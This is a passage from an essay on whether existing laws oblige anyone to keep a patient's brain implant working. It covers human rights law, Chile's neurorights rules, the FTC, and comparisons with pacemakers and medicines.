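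Human rights treaties bind the states that have ratified them. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* lists rights to privacy, health and mental integrity that could apply to implants. The right to mental integrity appears in the American Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but its scope is unsettled. Some scholars want new "neurorights", such as a right to psychological continuity. According to Zhao and Lin, another scholar, Bublitz, has replied that existing rights cover the main threats.

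Chile has binding rules of its own. In 2021 it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023), its Supreme Court ordered the company to delete brain data that one of its headsets had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. The order bound only that company and concerned data from a consumer product, so it offers little help to someone who is about to lose an implant.

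The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that treat neural data unfairly or deceptively, as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The commission might also be able to act against a company that falsely promised lifelong support, though this would be of limited use if the company had gone bankrupt.

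None of these binding rules clearly requires anyone to keep a patient's implant working. Cassinadri and Ienca describe a gap in the regulations on what sponsors and researchers owe participants once a trial ends.

### Pacemakers and medicines

Many people already depend on medical products they could not make or repair. The review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* reports the argument that BCIs may raise no special concern, because people have long used devices to replace broken parts of the body. A pacemaker keeps a person alive to do what they want, and they do not seem less free because a company built it.

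Leggett depended on her implant and had more control because of it, which is a good reply to the idea that dependence itself takes away control. Dependence on ordinary treatments can be more dangerous than hers was. Vooijs and colleagues describe a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died after surgeons removed their brain stimulators.

But a company may be able to change an implant's software at any time, which it can't do with a pill someone has already taken home. Also, only one company's device could run the algorithm fitted to Leggett's brain, while several manufacturers may make the same medicine.

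The other difference is that an implant that supplies the warnings a person acts on, or alters their mood, affects the evidence and judgement they would use to decide whether it was working. A patient whose pacemaker fails can usually still judge for themselves whether they feel faint. Some medicines, including antidepressants, also affect the evidence and judgement patients would use to assess them, which is one reason doctors ask how patients were before they started. Implant users could have a similar safeguard if they recorded their mood and what they wanted before each update, and could return to the previous version afterwards.
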